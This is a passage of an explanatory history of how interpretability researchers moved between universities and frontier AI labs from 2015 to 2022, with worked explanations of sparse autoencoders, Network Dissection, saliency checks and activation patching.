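# How researchers move between university interpretability groups and frontier AI labs

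## The groups, the kinds of move, and how influence can be traced

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside it (the weights), with no explanation of what they do. Since about 2015, researchers have tried to find that explanation both in universities and in frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

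Researchers move in both directions between university interpretability groups and frontier AI labs. Some bring a technique, a view of which problems matter, or a worry about dangerous AI. Others bring nothing their new colleagues could not have read in a paper, and the two cases look similar from the outside.

The field also has two traditions. One is university work on language models, which developed around computational linguistics conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it NLP (natural language processing) interpretability in *Mechanistic?* (2024). The other is mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model by its internal parts and their causal roles. Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared publicly in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers and soon came to refer to a separate community with roots in AI safety. Both communities now study language models, often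 with the same tools, which makes it harder to tell which one an idea or method came from.

### What researchers look for inside a network

When a network processes text, each layer turns its input into a list of numbers called its activations. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts whether a concept is present and causally affects what the model does with that concept. The structure is usually a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present more or less strongly. Single neurons make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

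A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example involves attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Given the sequence "ABABA", some heads locate an earlier "A" and others attend to whatever came after it, so the model predicts "B".

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it. To show that it does, researchers have to intervene on the model. In activation patching, for instance, they replace an internal activation in one run with its value from another run and measure how the output changes.

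Probes need a property that somebody has thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector h as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary of directions. An encoder turns h into a code z, with one number per dictionary entry. A decoder multiplies each entry by its number and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction ĥ. The standard loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

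L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a great many activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute sizes of the numbers in the code and multiplies the sum by λ, a constant that the researchers choose. A higher λ leaves fewer entries active.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (3, 4), the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and λ = 1. The code (3, 4, 0) rebuilds h exactly, so the error is 0, the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 and the loss is 7. The code (0, 0, 5) also rebuilds h exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), but its penalty is only 5, so training favours the single feature over the pair. The code (0, 0, 4.5) gives (2.7, 3.6), with an error of 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 and an even lower loss of 4.75, so the feature comes out weaker than it really is. Researchers call this shrinkage. One remedy, the top-k autoencoder,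 drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. The penalty also depends on the length of the directions. If the third direction were ten times as long, it would need a code of only 0.5, and the penalty would fall tenfold without any gain in sparsity, so researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1.

Researchers find out what a dictionary entry means by reading the passages on which it is most active. They have extracted millions of features this way, though Barez and colleagues warn that many may be illusory or play no causal part in the model.

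### Who employs them, and what each side offers

Author lists show fairly well where interpretability researchers work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at universities including MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Tel Aviv and Melbourne. The author list of Barez and colleagues adds Oxford, Edinburgh, the Technion and Boston University. Both papers also have many contributors from small independent organisations such as Apollo Research, EleutherAI and Goodfire, and a researcher may well pass through one of these on the way from a university to a lab.

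A company offers an interpretability researcher, first of all, access to its models. Researchers can't patch activations in a model they can reach only through a chat window, and the labs don't release the weights of their best models. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, a job advertisement on the company's site in January 2026, describes work on Sonnet and Haiku 3.5, two of its production models. University groups mostly make do with models whose weights anyone can download. Companies also offer more computing power. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, argue that few academic institutions can match the fixed costs of modern AI research.

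The advertisement also gave a salary range of $315,000 to $560,000 before equity, and by June 2026 Anthropic was offering $350,000 to $850,000 for the same role. Akcigit and colleagues studied pay across AI as a whole by linking the publications of 42,000 researchers in the United States to census records of their jobs. Between 2001 and 2021, earnings at the top 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars.

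Universities offer tenure, which lets a professor work on one question for a decade without a manager's consent. They also offer students, who do much of the research and take the group's habits with them when they graduate. Universities also give researchers freedom to publish, which seems to matter a good deal in practice. After a permanent move to industry, researchers in the census data wrote 65% fewer papers a year than similar people who changed jobs within academia. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) found a drop of about 57% five years after a move to a large technology firm, relative to researchers who took tenure-track posts. Neither figure is specific to interpretability, where the drop may be smaller, since the advertisement lists a long run of public papers and makes communicating results publicly part of the job.

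Some researchers also go into academia. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 65% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024, down from 77% in 2022, while the share taking academic jobs nearly doubled.

### Five kinds of move

An internship is a stay of a few months at a lab by a student who then returns to their university. Interns can carry ideas and methods in both directions, but they have little time to change what a large team does.

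A hire is a move from a university to a job at a lab, at any stage from student to full professor. Sometimes a group moves together. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton sold Google a start-up from his laboratory at the University of Toronto and joined Google with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever.

Researchers also move in the opposite direction, from a lab to a faculty post. This move deserves more attention than its frequency alone would warrant, because a new professor recruits students and can pass on habits to a whole group.

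In a dual appointment, a researcher holds a university post and a company post at the same time. A leave of absence, such as the one Fei-Fei Li took from Stanford to lead Google Cloud's AI work, is closer to a hire with a right of return.

The last kind of move is from a mentorship programme to a doctorate or a job. The best-known programme is MATS, an independent fellowship that pairs junior researchers with mentors in AI safety, many of whom work at labs. A trainee can learn a method from a lab mentor and take it to graduate school, which brings the method to a university without any lab researcher changing employer.

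### When a move counts as carrying something

A researcher counts as having carried a method to their new group only if they used it before the move, the group did not, and the group's later work uses it and credits them or their papers. The date they were hired is, on its own, weak evidence of influence.

In a hypothetical case, a doctoral student named Ana publishes a technique in 2022 for finding the attention heads that copy names, and a lab hires her in 2024. None of the lab's eleven earlier interpretability papers uses the technique. Two of its 2025 papers use it and cite Ana's paper, so her move passes the test for traceable influence.

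Changing one fact in Ana's case can change the result. If an engineer at the lab had already posted an experiment with the same technique in 2023, the move fails the test, however much Ana goes on to do with the technique. It also fails if the lab's papers use the technique but credit only a software library that a third group released, because the library is then the more likely route. If Ana spends two years training the lab's sparse autoencoders and never uses her own technique again, the move fails because she brought no method to the lab. But if she then becomes a professor in a department where nobody trains autoencoders, and her students start training them and cite the lab's papers, her move from the lab to the university passes.

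Even passing this test doesn't prove that Ana's move brought the technique to the lab, since the lab could have read her paper in 2022 without hiring anybody. If groups that hired nobody took up the technique just as fast, her arrival probably made little difference. Published techniques can spread without anyone changing jobs. Saphra and Wiegreffe list more than ten works that followed Anthropic's 2023 report on sparse autoencoders within about a year, too many and too soon for job changes to explain. Researchers can also share techniques by collaborating, without moving. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports that typically between 15% and 25% of AI preprints have both university and company authors.

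Shared code and data weaken the case further. Anyone can download Gemma Scope, a set of trained autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, so a student who uses one may never have met its makers.

Two groups may reach the same idea independently, because the field has two communities that for years did not read each other's work. Neuroscientists published work on sparse coding, the idea behind the autoencoder, in 1996, and two groups that both start from it need not have learnt anything from each other. Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again", and Saphra and Wiegreffe collected complaints from NLP researchers about mechanistic work that repeated older results.

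The rival explanation that is hardest to rule out is selection, in which labs hire people who already agree with them. In its advertisement, Anthropic asks for applicants who have "done some work on Interpretability". Miserocchi and colleagues have causal evidence that publications influence hiring in AI generally. They compared researchers whose first submission to ICLR, a leading AI conference, was accepted with researchers whose similar papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a large technology firm by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that, with the largest effect among students and postdocs. Firms that recruit based on published work will naturally hire people whose work they already like.

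Influence on motives is the hardest to separate from selection. Many people came to mechanistic interpretability because they feared that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so a new recruit at a safety-minded lab probably neither acquired that concern there nor introduced it. Citations don't help, because researchers don't cite sources for their worries. The evidence for motives and research priorities has to be dated statements, written or spoken, from before and after the move, and these are weaker evidence than the traces a method leaves.

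The test can also miss real influence, because researchers sometimes credit the wrong source. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, attributed activation patching to a paper from that year, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The test also works much better for some methods than for others. A new kind of autoencoder has a recognisable design, and we can date its first use at each place. But probes were so common by 2019 that a new one in a lab's paper is almost no evidence of who taught whom.

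### What the records leave out

There is no known complete register of moves between interpretability groups and frontier labs, and the large studies of scientific careers do not fully cover them. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) covers moves between firms. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) covers 11,535 professors who changed institution, but excludes those who left academia. It also counts a move only when a professor's old and new sets of employers do not overlap, so a professor who kept a chair and added a company job would not count as having moved. Miserocchi and colleagues follow people from universities into companies, but their six "top firms" include Google's parent, Alphabet, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. They also record enrolled students under their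 university, so their data do not show a summer spent at a lab.

The history therefore relies on CVs, the affiliations printed on papers, and surveys by training programmes, each of which is biased in a different way.

People write their own CVs, and they tend to name the employer but leave out the project, which is the detail needed to trace a method. Those who have left the field have little reason to keep a page up to date. Coverage is also thin. Miserocchi and colleagues started with almost 900,000 names on computer science papers and ended up with usable career histories for about 150,000 people.

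Affiliations on papers are dated only by publication, and an author may have changed jobs since doing the work. Sharkey and colleagues list Jeff Wu under Anthropic, with a footnote explaining that he did the work before he joined. Without the footnote, a reader would credit the wrong employer. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists Belinda Z. Li under both MIT and Anthropic, which could mean a dual appointment, an internship or a recent change of job. Researchers who go to companies also publish less, so they are harder to track through papers. Until mid-2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers put most of their work on blogs and forums, which databases of conference papers do not cover. Tax and employment records avoid some of these problems, but Akcigit and colleagues point out that theirs miss consulting income and so undercount professors with a second job.

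Surveys by programmes such as MATS are the only source that reaches people who have not published. But the programmes have an interest in good results, and former participants with jobs at famous labs are probably more willing to answer than those still looking. A graduate's success is also little evidence of what would have happened without the programme. Surveys can show where people went, but learning which ideas they brought with them still requires reading their papers from before and after the move.

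## 2015 to 2020: Early moves between Google, OpenAI and universities

Around 2015, machine learning mostly meant recognising images, and interpreting a network mostly meant making a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to the network's answer. Language received much less attention. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that even at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as any computational linguistics conference. Google is the company in most of these early careers because OpenAI opened only at the end of 2015 and Anthropic did not yet exist.

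### Chris Olah at Google and OpenAI

Olah has no university degree. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recalls that the adults in his life did not support his plans until he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on his own projects. An unsigned profile, IQ.wiki's *Chris Olah*, dates the fellowship to 2012 and places him at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, from 2014 to 2018 and at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020. Two publications fit those employment dates. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper he co-wrote, lists his affiliation as Google Brain, and OpenAI researchers published the first Circuits article, with Olah as lead author, in March 2020.

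Olah never belonged to a university group, so university researchers in these years learnt from him mainly by reading his work. He made this easier in 2017 by helping to start Distill, a free online journal for unusually clear explanations. He wanted to reduce what he calls research debt, the extra effort people must later make to understand badly explained results. Distill published his work from both Google and OpenAI.

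It is hard to say what Olah took from Google to OpenAI, and feature visualisation is an example. In this technique, researchers start with an image of random noise and adjust its pixels step by step to raise the activation of a chosen neuron, until the image shows what the neuron responds to. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal described it in 2009. Olah and two Google colleagues improved it and published a guide in Distill in 2017, and the OpenAI team then used it throughout the Circuits articles. This nearly passes the test for traceable influence, but OpenAI researchers could have learned the technique from Distill. They were also studying single neurons before Olah arrived. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found one neuron in a language model that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative.

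The case is stronger for a research programme than for a technique. In 2015 Olah compared neural networks to computer programs, and Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the later idea of reverse engineering a network to that comparison. The Circuits articles put that idea into practice. One neuron in the network they studied responds to cars. Its weights from a window-detecting neuron are strongly positive at the top of its field of view, and its weights from a wheel-detecting neuron are strongly positive at the bottom, so it responds when windows sit above wheels. This explanation comes from reading the weights, as a programmer might read code. Some neurons are harder to explain, such as one in the same network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

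The network was InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which Google researchers had designed in 2014. The design reached both OpenAI and MIT through publication. The series ran until April 2021, by which time several of its authors had left for Anthropic.

### David Bau leaves Google for MIT

Bau moved from industry to a university after more than twenty years as a software engineer. According to his CV, he worked at Google from 2004 to 2015. He created the chat service Google Talk, worked on searches for people, and then spent six years on Image Search. He had abandoned a doctorate at Cornell in the 1990s.

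In *Reinvention*, a post on his own site, Bau (2017) gives his reasons for leaving. He argues that people should program computers, but that his industry was building computers that program people. He stopped working on search and built Pencil Code, a site that teaches children to program. He began the project alongside Hal Abelson, an MIT professor who had a desk at Google's Boston office, and their conversations persuaded him that he could change more with ideas than with products.

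Bau spent his first year at MIT working with Rob Miller, who builds tools that make programming easier to learn, and had not gone there to study the insides of neural networks. His CV, however, lists only Antonio Torralba's computer vision laboratory for the whole doctorate. His coursework seems to have changed his direction. He took classes in security and in deep learning for vision, and in September 2015 he observed in *Starting at MIT* that systems built without detailed intention were beating those that people had designed on purpose. He asked how people were then supposed to improve or evaluate their software.

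### How Network Dissection works

His answer began with *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which measures how well each unit of an image network matches a concept that people have a word for. A unit here is one channel of a convolutional layer. It applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so its activations form a grid of numbers. Bolei Zhou, the joint first author, had shown with colleagues in 2015 that single units in a scene-recognition network act as detectors for objects such as table lamps, but people had to look at the images and decide what each unit detected.

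The new method doesn't need them, but it does need a large set of images in which people have already marked where each concept appears, mostly pixel by pixel. The MIT group merged several existing collections into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes.

The program runs every image through the network and records the activations of each unit k. It then finds a threshold T for that unit such that only 0.5% of its activations, over all positions in all images, are higher. It enlarges the unit's grid to the size of the image and keeps the region where the activation reaches T. Call that region M, and call the region that people labelled with concept c, say "lamp", L. The score is the intersection over union,

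IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over all images that have labels of the relevant category, in this case objects.

Suppose there are only three such images. In the first, the unit is active on 400 pixels, the lamp covers 500, and 300 pixels belong to both, so the union is 400 + 500 − 300 = 600. In the second, the unit is active on 100 pixels, none of them on the lamp, which covers 200, so the intersection is 0 and the union is 300. The third has no lamp, but the unit is active on 300 pixels of a sofa, which adds 300 to the union. Misses and false alarms both lower the score, which is 300 / (600 + 300 + 300) = 0.25.

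Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its score is above 0.04. This cut-off is lenient, since 58 shared pixels would have been enough in the example, instead of 300. They report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. If a unit passes for several concepts, the program keeps only the one with the highest score, which hides neurons like the one for cats and cars. It also can't recognise a concept that is missing from Broden. When the group asked people to check the results for AlexNet, they accepted 71% of the program's labels at the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. At the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the program's labels.

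In a 2013 paper, several Google researchers and their coauthors reported no difference in interpretability between individual units and random mixtures of units. To test this, the MIT group applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing each unit with a mixture of all of them. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network classifies images exactly as well as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training had aligned many concepts with individual units, even though the network's accuracy did not depend on this alignment.

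### Did any of it come from Google?

As far as the paper shows, nothing in the method came from Bau's time at Google. All five authors were at MIT, the method builds directly on Zhou's earlier work, and Bau is not known to have done anything similar at Google. His six years of handling images at very large scale there may have made him quicker at building such a system, but the influence of general engineering skill can't be traced clearly enough to pass the test. Google did supply one of the network designs, and the acknowledgements list awards from Google and Amazon and a Facebook fellowship for Zhou.

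A better candidate is Bau's concern that people should understand and control computers. Pencil Code dates from 2013, when he was still at Google. In the blog post announcing *Network Dissection*, Bau (2017) describes the work as one corner of the problem of keeping "human comprehension and control" over complex systems. His fullest account of his Google years dates from two years after he left, and people tend to make their careers sound more consistent than they were. Still, Pencil Code and the 2015 post both support this explanation, so Bau probably had the concern before he took up interpretability at MIT.

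After his doctorate, Bau spent a year at Harvard in the laboratory of Martin Wattenberg, one of the Google researchers who became Harvard professors. He became an assistant professor at Northeastern University in 2022. By 2024, several of his graduate students were working on the insides of large networks, as he notes in *Reinvented*.

### Julius Adebayo and the saliency checks

Network Dissection looks at what a unit represents, whereas saliency maps are supposed to explain a single answer. By 2017 researchers had many ways to make these maps, and they often judged the results by whether they looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether the maps depended on the network at all.

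Julius Adebayo worked on the paper as a member of the Google AI Residency, a programme that brought newcomers in to do deep-learning research with Google Brain. He could be mistaken for a student intern because he gave an MIT e-mail address on the paper, while his five co-authors gave Google ones. In an interview that Google (2017) published in December of that year, he describes himself as a current resident who had come from a start-up. He had two master's degrees from MIT but was not a student at the time. He began his doctorate there after the residency, so he was closer to a trainee going on to graduate school than to an intern.

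In their main test, Adebayo and colleagues made a saliency map for an image using a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and made the map again. Randomising the weights erases what the network learnt, so a map that explains what it learnt should change. They randomised Inception v3, a later Google network, in 17 stages from the output down, and also tested smaller networks. They compared the maps by eye and with several measures of similarity. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real ones.

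The simplest kind of map, the gradient, shows how much the network's score for an answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. It passed, as did a method called GradCAM. Guided backpropagation computes a similar quantity but discards negative values on the way back through the network. It failed because its maps hardly changed even when no learnt weights were left. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed. The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained network.

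Some methods that multiply the gradient by the image gave a mixed result. After several stages of randomisation, the signed values no longer agreed, but an outline of the bird in the original photograph stayed visible in maps that ignored signs. A network with two inputs and no hidden layers shows why. Let the score be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights (2, −1) and an image of two pixels, (3, 0), where the 0 is black background. The gradient equals the weights, so replacing them with random weights (−0.5, 4) clearly changes it. Multiplying the gradient by the image gives (6, 0) before the replacement and (−1.5, 0) after. The sign flips, but many displays ignore signs and scale the brightest pixel to 1, so they show (1, 0) both times.

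The verdict on guided backpropagation can be disputed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains one object, a map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight it. The study therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures. The original test can still show that a map of an ordinary photograph is insensitive to the network's weights, but it is a weaker reason to prefer one method over another than it first seemed.

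Adebayo became interested in interpretability at MIT. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, Adebayo (2022) traces this interest to a privacy law course taught partly by Hal Abelson, who had also influenced Bau and later supervised the thesis. At Google he came to deep learning as a self-described sceptic and began testing its explanations. He worked there with Been Kim, who had joined Google Brain after a doctorate at MIT (Google Research, *Been Kim*).

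He then took this work back to MIT. In his thesis, he repeated the weight randomisation on another network and examined whether explanations help people find faults in a model, with mostly discouraging results. Kim and Michael Muelly, who also co-wrote the 2018 paper, collaborated on several of the papers in the thesis. This is the clearest transfer from a company to a university in the period, but a narrow one, because there is no sign that the rest of Abelson's group adopted the test.

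Olah has said that he chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish circuits from saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the 2018 paper as one of seven that had made researchers doubt such maps. Olah and Adebayo were probably both at Google Brain in 2017, but so much criticism of the maps had been published that Olah didn't need to hear it from a colleague.

### Yonatan Belinkov and the study of language

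NLP interpretability grew mainly in universities. From about 2016 its researchers studied what language models had learnt about grammar and meaning, and Belinkov was one of the first to do this at length. In two 2017 papers, written during his doctorate at MIT, he and his colleagues trained probes on each layer of translation networks to see where the networks stored information such as a word's part of speech. His 2018 thesis covered translation and speech recognition. He later became a professor at the Technion in Israel, so in this case the ideas passed from one university to another.

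Belinkov also helped to found the BlackboxNLP workshop, first held in 2018. Researchers who analysed language models had often struggled to find an audience, and the workshop immediately became one of the most popular at the Association for Computational Linguistics' conferences. Its peer-reviewed proceedings gave them a place to publish, as Distill did for Olah. In 2020 the association added an interpretability track to its main conference.

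Image and language researchers nevertheless ran into similar problems. In 2018, while Adebayo and colleagues were testing saliency methods by randomising image networks, language researchers reported that some probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. If a probe does well on random representations, its success is little evidence of what the network learned in training. The saliency tests used nearly the same reasoning. Both groups could use it without anyone changing jobs, since comparison with something random is a standard control in any experimental science. Their vocabulary also overlapped. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Belinkov's thesis, which appeared two years before the first Circuits article, as an example of NLP researchers using "mechanisms" for a network's internal algorithms.

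Companies influenced this tradition mostly through the models they released. The field grew quickly once Transformers became common. The original Transformer came from Google, as did BERT, a language model that university groups studied intensively. Bau, who had worked on images, and Belinkov, who had worked on language, eventually collaborated as university researchers. The first conference paper that Bau lists with Belinkov, on how a language model stores facts, dates from 2022.

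### What they said they were working for

Of these four, Olah showed the clearest early sign of being motivated by safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he wrote with Dario Amodei and others in 2016, is about how machine learning systems might cause harmful accidents. If the dates are right, he was already concerned about safety when he moved to OpenAI about two years later.

When Bau wrote in 2017 about "one of the principal challenges facing humanity", he was thinking of programmers and citizens who no longer understood the systems around them. The phrase is close to the language of AI safety, but he did not mention an AI that might act against people. Adebayo told Google's interviewer that he wanted guarantees that machine learning would be "safe and reliable" in use, and named bias, privacy and security as his subjects. The saliency paper gives similar reasons for wanting explanations,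 such as finding faults in a model and meeting legal requirements. Researchers in NLP interpretability usually said their aim was scientific, to learn how the models worked and what information about language the models contained.

Funders had their own aims. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, supported *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the MIT study, through its explainable AI programme. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a lot of AI safety research, paid for Adebayo's doctorate. He says the grant came without conditions, so it is better evidence of the foundation's interests than of what he worked on.

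## 2021 to 2022: Anthropic's founding and research outside universities

In 2021 several former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. Olah, who had spent years studying the weights of image networks, led interpretability research at the new company. Some of his co-authors on OpenAI's Circuits articles did not go with him. Three of them, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Chelsea Voss, appear only in the acknowledgements of Anthropic's first interpretability paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). But eight of that paper's 25 authors had helped to write OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, so Anthropic started with people who had built one of the largest language models of the time.

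### From images to language

Olah led the Circuits work at OpenAI, and when he moved to Anthropic he led research there with the same aim. Elhage and colleagues name Circuits as the project they want to repeat for language models.

His techniques were harder to transfer. In an image network, the weights between two neurons form a small picture, like the one that put windows above wheels. The weights in a Transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, don't form such pictures. For each position in the text, a Transformer keeps a running list of numbers, which the Anthropic team called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its result to it. Because the results are summed, researchers can multiply out the weights along each route from input to output and study the routes one at a time.

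The team began with the smallest models it could make. A model with no layers has only two matrices. W_E turns the current token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, and W_U turns that list into a score for every possible next token. The product W_U W_E is one big table of word pairs, so the model can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" and not much more. With one layer of attention heads, and a few technical details left out, the scores become

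s = W_U W_E tₙ + Σₕ Σⱼ aₕⱼ W_U W_Oʰ W_Vʰ W_E tⱼ

where tₙ is the current token, tⱼ is the token at position j, and aₕⱼ is how strongly head h attends to that position. W_Vʰ and W_Oʰ are the head's own weights, which determine what it copies and how it writes the result. The new term lets an earlier word change the prediction, and researchers can read off which words raise which predictions without running the model.

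With two layers, heads can work in pairs, like those that complete "ABABA". A head in the first layer marks each position with the token just before it. A head in the second layer, called an induction head, attends to a position marked "A" and predicts the token there, "B". Anthropic argued in its next paper, in March 2022, that induction heads account for much of a large model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

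These small models had no MLP layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons that hold about two thirds of a standard Transformer's weights. Elhage and colleagues call this omission a major weakness. They had tried to interpret the neurons in language models, with much less success than the Circuits team had with image models.

### Publishing on a website

Olah's team would once have sent this work to the journal Distill, but it had gone on hiatus. The team instead built a website, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, following the example of the researcher David Ha, who made websites for his own projects. By the end of 2022, the site had four main papers, as well as exercises, rough video talks and PySvelte, a free library for making interactive diagrams. Students could learn the method without working at Anthropic. The forum post *transformer circuits*, which announced the first paper, recommended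 watching the whole series of videos.

Anthropic kept its most useful interpretability tool, Garcon, internal and published only a description of it. Garcon, which Nelson Elhage built with colleagues, gave the company's researchers easy access to the activations and weights of models of any size.

Self-publishing also meant that the papers did not need approval from outside referees, though the team invited comments and replications. The team later found a bug in one of its libraries and posted a correction beside the original paper. The bug had affected one diagram, which showed more interaction between attention heads once corrected.

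### Two communities studying the same models

University researchers had been studying language models for about five years when Anthropic's first paper appeared. Saphra and Wiegreffe call what followed a historical accident. Mechanistic interpretability had been new in computer vision, but in language research its goals and methods continued work others were already doing.

Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Often, what drew them in was the argument that language models posed an existential risk, which understanding the models better might reduce. They wrote on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, talked on Discord and Slack, and met at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication because they thought their findings could speed up the development of dangerous AI, while others wanted more contact with academics. NLP researchers were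 mostly absent from these forums. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have taken this as a lack of interest, when many of those researchers did not know the community existed.

The dispute became public when mechanistic researchers began to publish at academic conferences. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov complained that one paper on controlling language models through their internal representations ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Other university researchers objected that particular findings were not new. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that popular guides to the field often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a student who relies on one may never learn of earlier work. They also list old debates that the newcomers were repeating, such as the debate over correlation and causation.

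The complaint is less fair to Anthropic's first paper than to some later work. Elhage and colleagues discuss earlier research on attention heads and on BERT, say that most of their mathematical observations were not new, and refer readers to a review because they could not cover the literature adequately. They say their goal was different because they wanted to explain a whole computation from input to output, not just describe where heads attend. Their work on induction heads supports that claim, since it explained how two heads work together, while earlier studies had described individual heads with predictable behaviour. The result also excited NLP researchers.

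When a forum reader asked why safety researchers seemed to dismiss academic interpretability, Neel Nanda, who had worked on that paper, explained why he found much of it less useful. He wrote that careful mechanistic work is hard and often qualitative, so it fits badly with a field that rewards higher benchmark scores. This makes it difficult to publish, and a good supervisor might well steer a doctoral student away from it. He thought many academics judged an explanation by whether people found it helpful, which does not show that it is true of the model. Others, in his view, relied too much on elegant abstractions such as syntax trees and too little on what was happening inside the network.

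Nanda admitted that he had not read widely and might simply be prejudiced. His point about publishing is persuasive because it explains how capable researchers could neglect a good question. The objection to human ratings applies to much of the work on explaining AI decisions, but not to the NLP researchers who were already changing activations inside language models and measuring the effect.

Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the NLP community themselves, although they discussed the paper with both Nanda and Olah. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), writing from a Polish university, give much the same account in *Unboxing the Black Box*, but they cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for it, so it is not independent confirmation. Their claim that the goal of AI safety united both communities also fits poorly with the linguistic questions that many NLP researchers were studying.

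Both sides tried to engage with each other. Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to NLP conferences, and the BlackboxNLP workshop held a panel on the divide in 2023. Nanda conceded there that his community had begun to take part in general machine learning conferences but not in specialised NLP ones.

### How activation patching works

Activation patching became a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, and university researchers had used it first. It needs two prompts that differ in one detail. Take "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should end in "Mary", and a second version in which Mary gives the bag, which should end in "John". The first is the clean prompt and the second is the corrupted one. A researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the clean run, and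 lets the model finish. The effect of the patch is

E = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

where m is a measure of the output. A common choice is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". If the patch changes nothing, E is 0, and if it fully restores the clean answer, E is 1.

Suppose m is 6 on the clean prompt and −6 on the corrupted one. Patching one attention head raises m on the corrupted prompt to −3. Then E = (−3 + 6) / (6 + 6) = 0.25, so patching this head alone restores a quarter of the difference.

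How important the head appears depends heavily on the measure. If "Mary" and "John" are the only candidates, the same patch raises the probability of "Mary" from 0.2% to only 4.7%, compared with almost 100% in the clean run. The head restores less than 5% of the difference in probability, so it looks unimportant. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda advises against using probabilities for this reason.

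He also points out that patching can miss components that work together. If the model needs two pieces of information, restoring either one alone does nothing. If it has two copies of the same information, the opposite experiment fails, because corrupting one copy in the clean run leaves the other intact. Researchers therefore often patch in both directions.

### From gender bias to stored facts

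Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used this kind of intervention in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) to study gender bias in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model with public weights. Most of them worked at Harvard, the Technion or Tel Aviv University. Jesse Vig was then at the Palo Alto Research Center, a corporate laboratory, and later joined Salesforce.

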